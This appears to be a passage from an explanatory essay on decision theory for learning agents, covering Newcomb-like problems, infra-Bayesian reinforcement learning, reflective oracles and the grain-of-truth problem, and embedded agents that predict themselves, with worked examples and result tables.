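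Converging can also leave an agent worse off than not converging. In one of their examples, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. An agent that always plays rock always draws, so it earns 0. But that policy isn't ratifiable, because paper would beat the opponent's rock. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time. It earns ⅓ × 1 − ⅓ × 10 = −3 on average, the lowest average payoff of any policy.

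Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax and ε-greedy learners never converge in this game. In their runs, ε-greedy learners switched from move to move in longer and longer cycles. During a long stretch of playing rock 99% of the time, such a learner averages about −0.09 per round, which is much better than if it had converged.

The trouble depends on how the predictor works. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) tested simple learners on a version of Newcomb's problem about underwater repair robots, in which the prediction matched the robot's action with a fixed probability. The learners came to choose the action with the higher expected utility, which was to repair if that probability was above 75%. They could do this because the average reward for the action included the benefit of being predictable, as it does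 for AIXI.

Value-based learners can be far-sighted about the effects of their actions if their discount factor is close to 1, but according to the theorem, they don't account for the effects of their policy. A learner could avoid this by comparing policies. It might take one box for 100 rounds and both boxes for the next 100, and find that the first policy averaged 10 and the second 5. This works only if the problem keeps recurring, the predictor responds to the current policy, and the trials leave no lasting effects. Bell and colleagues suggest that learners could estimate the value of a policy directly, but they did not test this.

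### Planning for the worst model

To compare policies without trying them, an agent needs to know how the world would respond to each one. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, is a theory for agents that can't expect their hypotheses to include the true world. Such an agent keeps a set of models and judges each policy by the worst of them. If Ψ(π) is the set of models for policy π, it chooses the policy that maximises

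min E(reward | π, m), taken over all models m in Ψ(π).

The agent applies the minimum only to Knightian uncertainty, where it has no grounds for assigning probabilities. It still uses ordinary probabilities elsewhere.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, present what they describe as the first working implementation. One of their tests has two levers. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism chooses both probabilities again each round. The worst case is 0.3 for the first lever and 0.4 for the second, so the agent always pulls the second. It does this even if the first has paid more often, because an adversary might have arranged those payments to mislead it.

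Since Ψ depends on π, a model can include predictors that respond to the policy. In the Newcomb task, the transparent box always holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the probability p that the agent takes one box, and with accuracy α it predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The policy's expected payoff is therefore

10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

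Its slope in p is 20α − 11, which is zero at α = 0.55, so the agent should always take one box when the accuracy α is above 0.55 and both boxes when it is below. With α = 0.9, for example, taking one box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. In simulations of 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach also found the best policies in Death in Damascus, its asymmetric variant and a coordination game, some of which require mixed policies.

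The agent thus fully accounted for the prediction channel, which value-based learners miss, but it didn't learn how the channel worked. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it only had to score a list of candidate policies, much as Shah's trainer does. Pessimism had no role in this task because the agent had no uncertainty about the predictor.

The theory also has a feature that an updateless agent could use. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds the value it expected from them to the value of those that remain. In counterfactual mugging, after the coin lands heads, a policy of paying would still be worth ½ × $10,000 from the tails history minus ½ × $100, or $4,950, the same as before the toss. The agent would lose this advantage if it then rescaled the values for each policy separately, because with a single model the rescaling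 turns the rule back into ordinary Bayesian updating. Aryal and colleagues did not test counterfactual mugging, and their agent did not update in the Newcomb task.

Their main learning experiment measures how much pessimism helps and hurts. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better lever also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the lever with the higher expected reward, but started with different beliefs about the risk. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than one that knows the true world.

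| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and no better than one with the right prior. It did much worse where most worlds were safe, with a regret of 39.6, which is the regret from pulling the worse lever 99 times.

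These are very small tests. The implementation handles only problems whose state doesn't change, with a finite number of outcomes and few hypotheses, so it provides no evidence about far-sightedness. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step decisions to future work.

### Learners that have to predict one another

The predictors so far followed fixed rules. If they are learners too, each agent has to form beliefs about agents that are forming beliefs about it. In game theory, an agent's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what the other players actually do. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that if players in an infinitely repeated game have such priors and respond optimally to their beliefs, they eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium.

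Priors that satisfy this condition are hard to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player expects the other to use a policy from a certain set. The policies in this set cooperate until some fixed round, or forever, but switch to permanent defection as soon as the opponent defects. Each player's best response is then also in the set. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response may be a policy outside the enlarged set. A prior that covers only the enlarged set gives that policy zero probability.

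Adding the missing policy to one player's prior doesn't solve the problem, because it changes that player's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may then be missing from the other player's prior. AIXI has the same problem. Its prior covers environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, but no such program can reproduce AIXI itself, so when two AIXIs interact, neither one's prior contains a grain of truth about the other.

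Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can call the oracle. Given a program and a number p, it answers yes if the program's probability of outputting 1 is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The random answers prevent the kind of contradiction that defeated the learner at the gambling machine. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the answer would be wrong either way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and at that probability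 the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions A and B. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(A) − V(B) + 1)/2, where V(A) and V(B) are the values of the actions on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½. If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes A. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random. An optimal agent is therefore a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class of programs that its opponents consider.

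No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that approach the right answers, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

Even with a grain of truth, a Bayesian agent may fail to learn if it doesn't know what game it is in. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with repeated matching pennies, where a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth 0. One player repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds. The other always shows heads and wins one third. Either could win every round by changing policy. But suppose each is 90% sure that any change would bring a reward of 0 forever. Changing is then worth at most 0.1 per round, so neither player changes or discovers that this belief is false.

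Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as though that hypothesis were true, and then draws again, so it sometimes tries actions it considers unpromising. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling, then for any ε > 0, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1.

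*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2016 work did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The two papers have two authors in common. The 2025 paper solves the problem for repeated games whose rules the players know, and in these games ordinary Bayesian players converge to near-equilibrium without Thompson sampling. It also extends the oracle to programs with more than two possible outputs.

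These agents are far-sighted, again up to a discount factor, and they learn to predict one another along the path of play. But they converge to the kind of outcome that Shah's agent improves on. Wyeth and colleagues explain why by proving that the environment each player faces depends on the other players' policies but not on its own. A player can influence the others through its moves, for instance by building a reputation, but they can't read its policy. In Conitzer's game, playing U and L in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the theorem allows the row player to end up with 1 per round instead of the 2.5 she could get by committing.

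This isn't entirely a defect of the learners, since Shah's agent has its advantage only because nobody else has an outside search. In a theory where all players are equally powerful, at least one of them can't have that advantage.

The theory also assumes that all players consult the same oracle. This ends the regress in which players simulate each other, because the oracle's answers are already fixed and consistent. Real agents would need some other way to coordinate on a single consistent set of answers.

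### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues try to recover some of the prediction channel by removing AIXI's separation between agent and environment. Their embedded agents have hypotheses about whole universes, and each hypothesis predicts the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. The agent updates its beliefs on its actions too, so an action can be evidence about what other agents will do.

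Suppose an agent is about to play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the twin case. If the other player cooperates, it gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, and otherwise 0 and 1. It considers four universes:

| Universe | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 40% |
| Both defect | 40% |
| Only the agent cooperates | 10% |
| Only the other player cooperates | 10% |

If the agent cooperates, only the first and third universes remain possible, so the other player cooperates with probability 80%. Cooperating is therefore worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. By the same reasoning, defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. A causal reasoner would expect the other player to cooperate with probability 50% either way, so it would defect.

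Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple universes creates such links by itself. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long, describing a universe with two copies of it takes those bits only once, while describing one with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. They prove that under a prior of this kind, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. This doesn't guarantee cooperation, because with the payoffs above, the agent cooperates only if it thinks the other player's move is more than 75% likely to match its own.

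The theory replaces Nash equilibrium with two new concepts. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices are linked to those of other agents. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents take account of the links that really exist. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation between identical agents can be an embedded equilibrium, though it isn't a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium and, under further conditions, approach an embedded equilibrium.

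The agents can achieve this without planning their whole lives. One version compares its available actions by assuming it will afterwards behave as its model of itself predicts. As it learns that it usually picks the better action, its predictions come to include the better actions it will pick later. Under some additional assumptions, its behaviour then approaches that of an agent that plans without limit. The same model also predicts how other agents will learn, whereas opponent-shaping methods often assume that the other agents aren't shaping anyone themselves.

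Consistent predictions require a grain of truth about the entire universe. This condition is stranger than the one for ordinary learners because the true universe contains the agent. Changing the agent's prior changes its behavior, and therefore the truth that the prior must include. Meulemans and colleagues show that suitable priors exist, using either reflective oracles or their own construction, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can predict universes containing agents that use it.

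The agents also need a "grain of uncertainty", meaning they give every possible history a positive probability. Otherwise, an agent that was certain it would cooperate could not work out what to expect if it defected. Even with a grain of uncertainty, two agents that always cooperate may remain wrong about what happens when one of them defects, because they never observe it. This is one reason the theorem guarantees only a subjective equilibrium.

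Embedded agents recover far-sightedness and part of the benefit of being predictable. In Conitzer's game, if the row player believes the column player will choose R when she plays D and L when she plays U, she plays D and earns 2. But she judges a mixture by the average value of its actions, so she never sees a gain from mixing. Shah's agent earns 2.5 against a column player who responds to its probabilities, because the outside search scores the mixture itself.

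These learners do not become updateless. Meulemans and colleagues considered functional decision theory but found it hard to formalize for a series of decisions and far from how current prediction models work, so they chose an evidential theory that evaluates single actions. Their agent can cooperate with its twin, but in counterfactual mugging it refuses to pay once it has seen the coin land heads.
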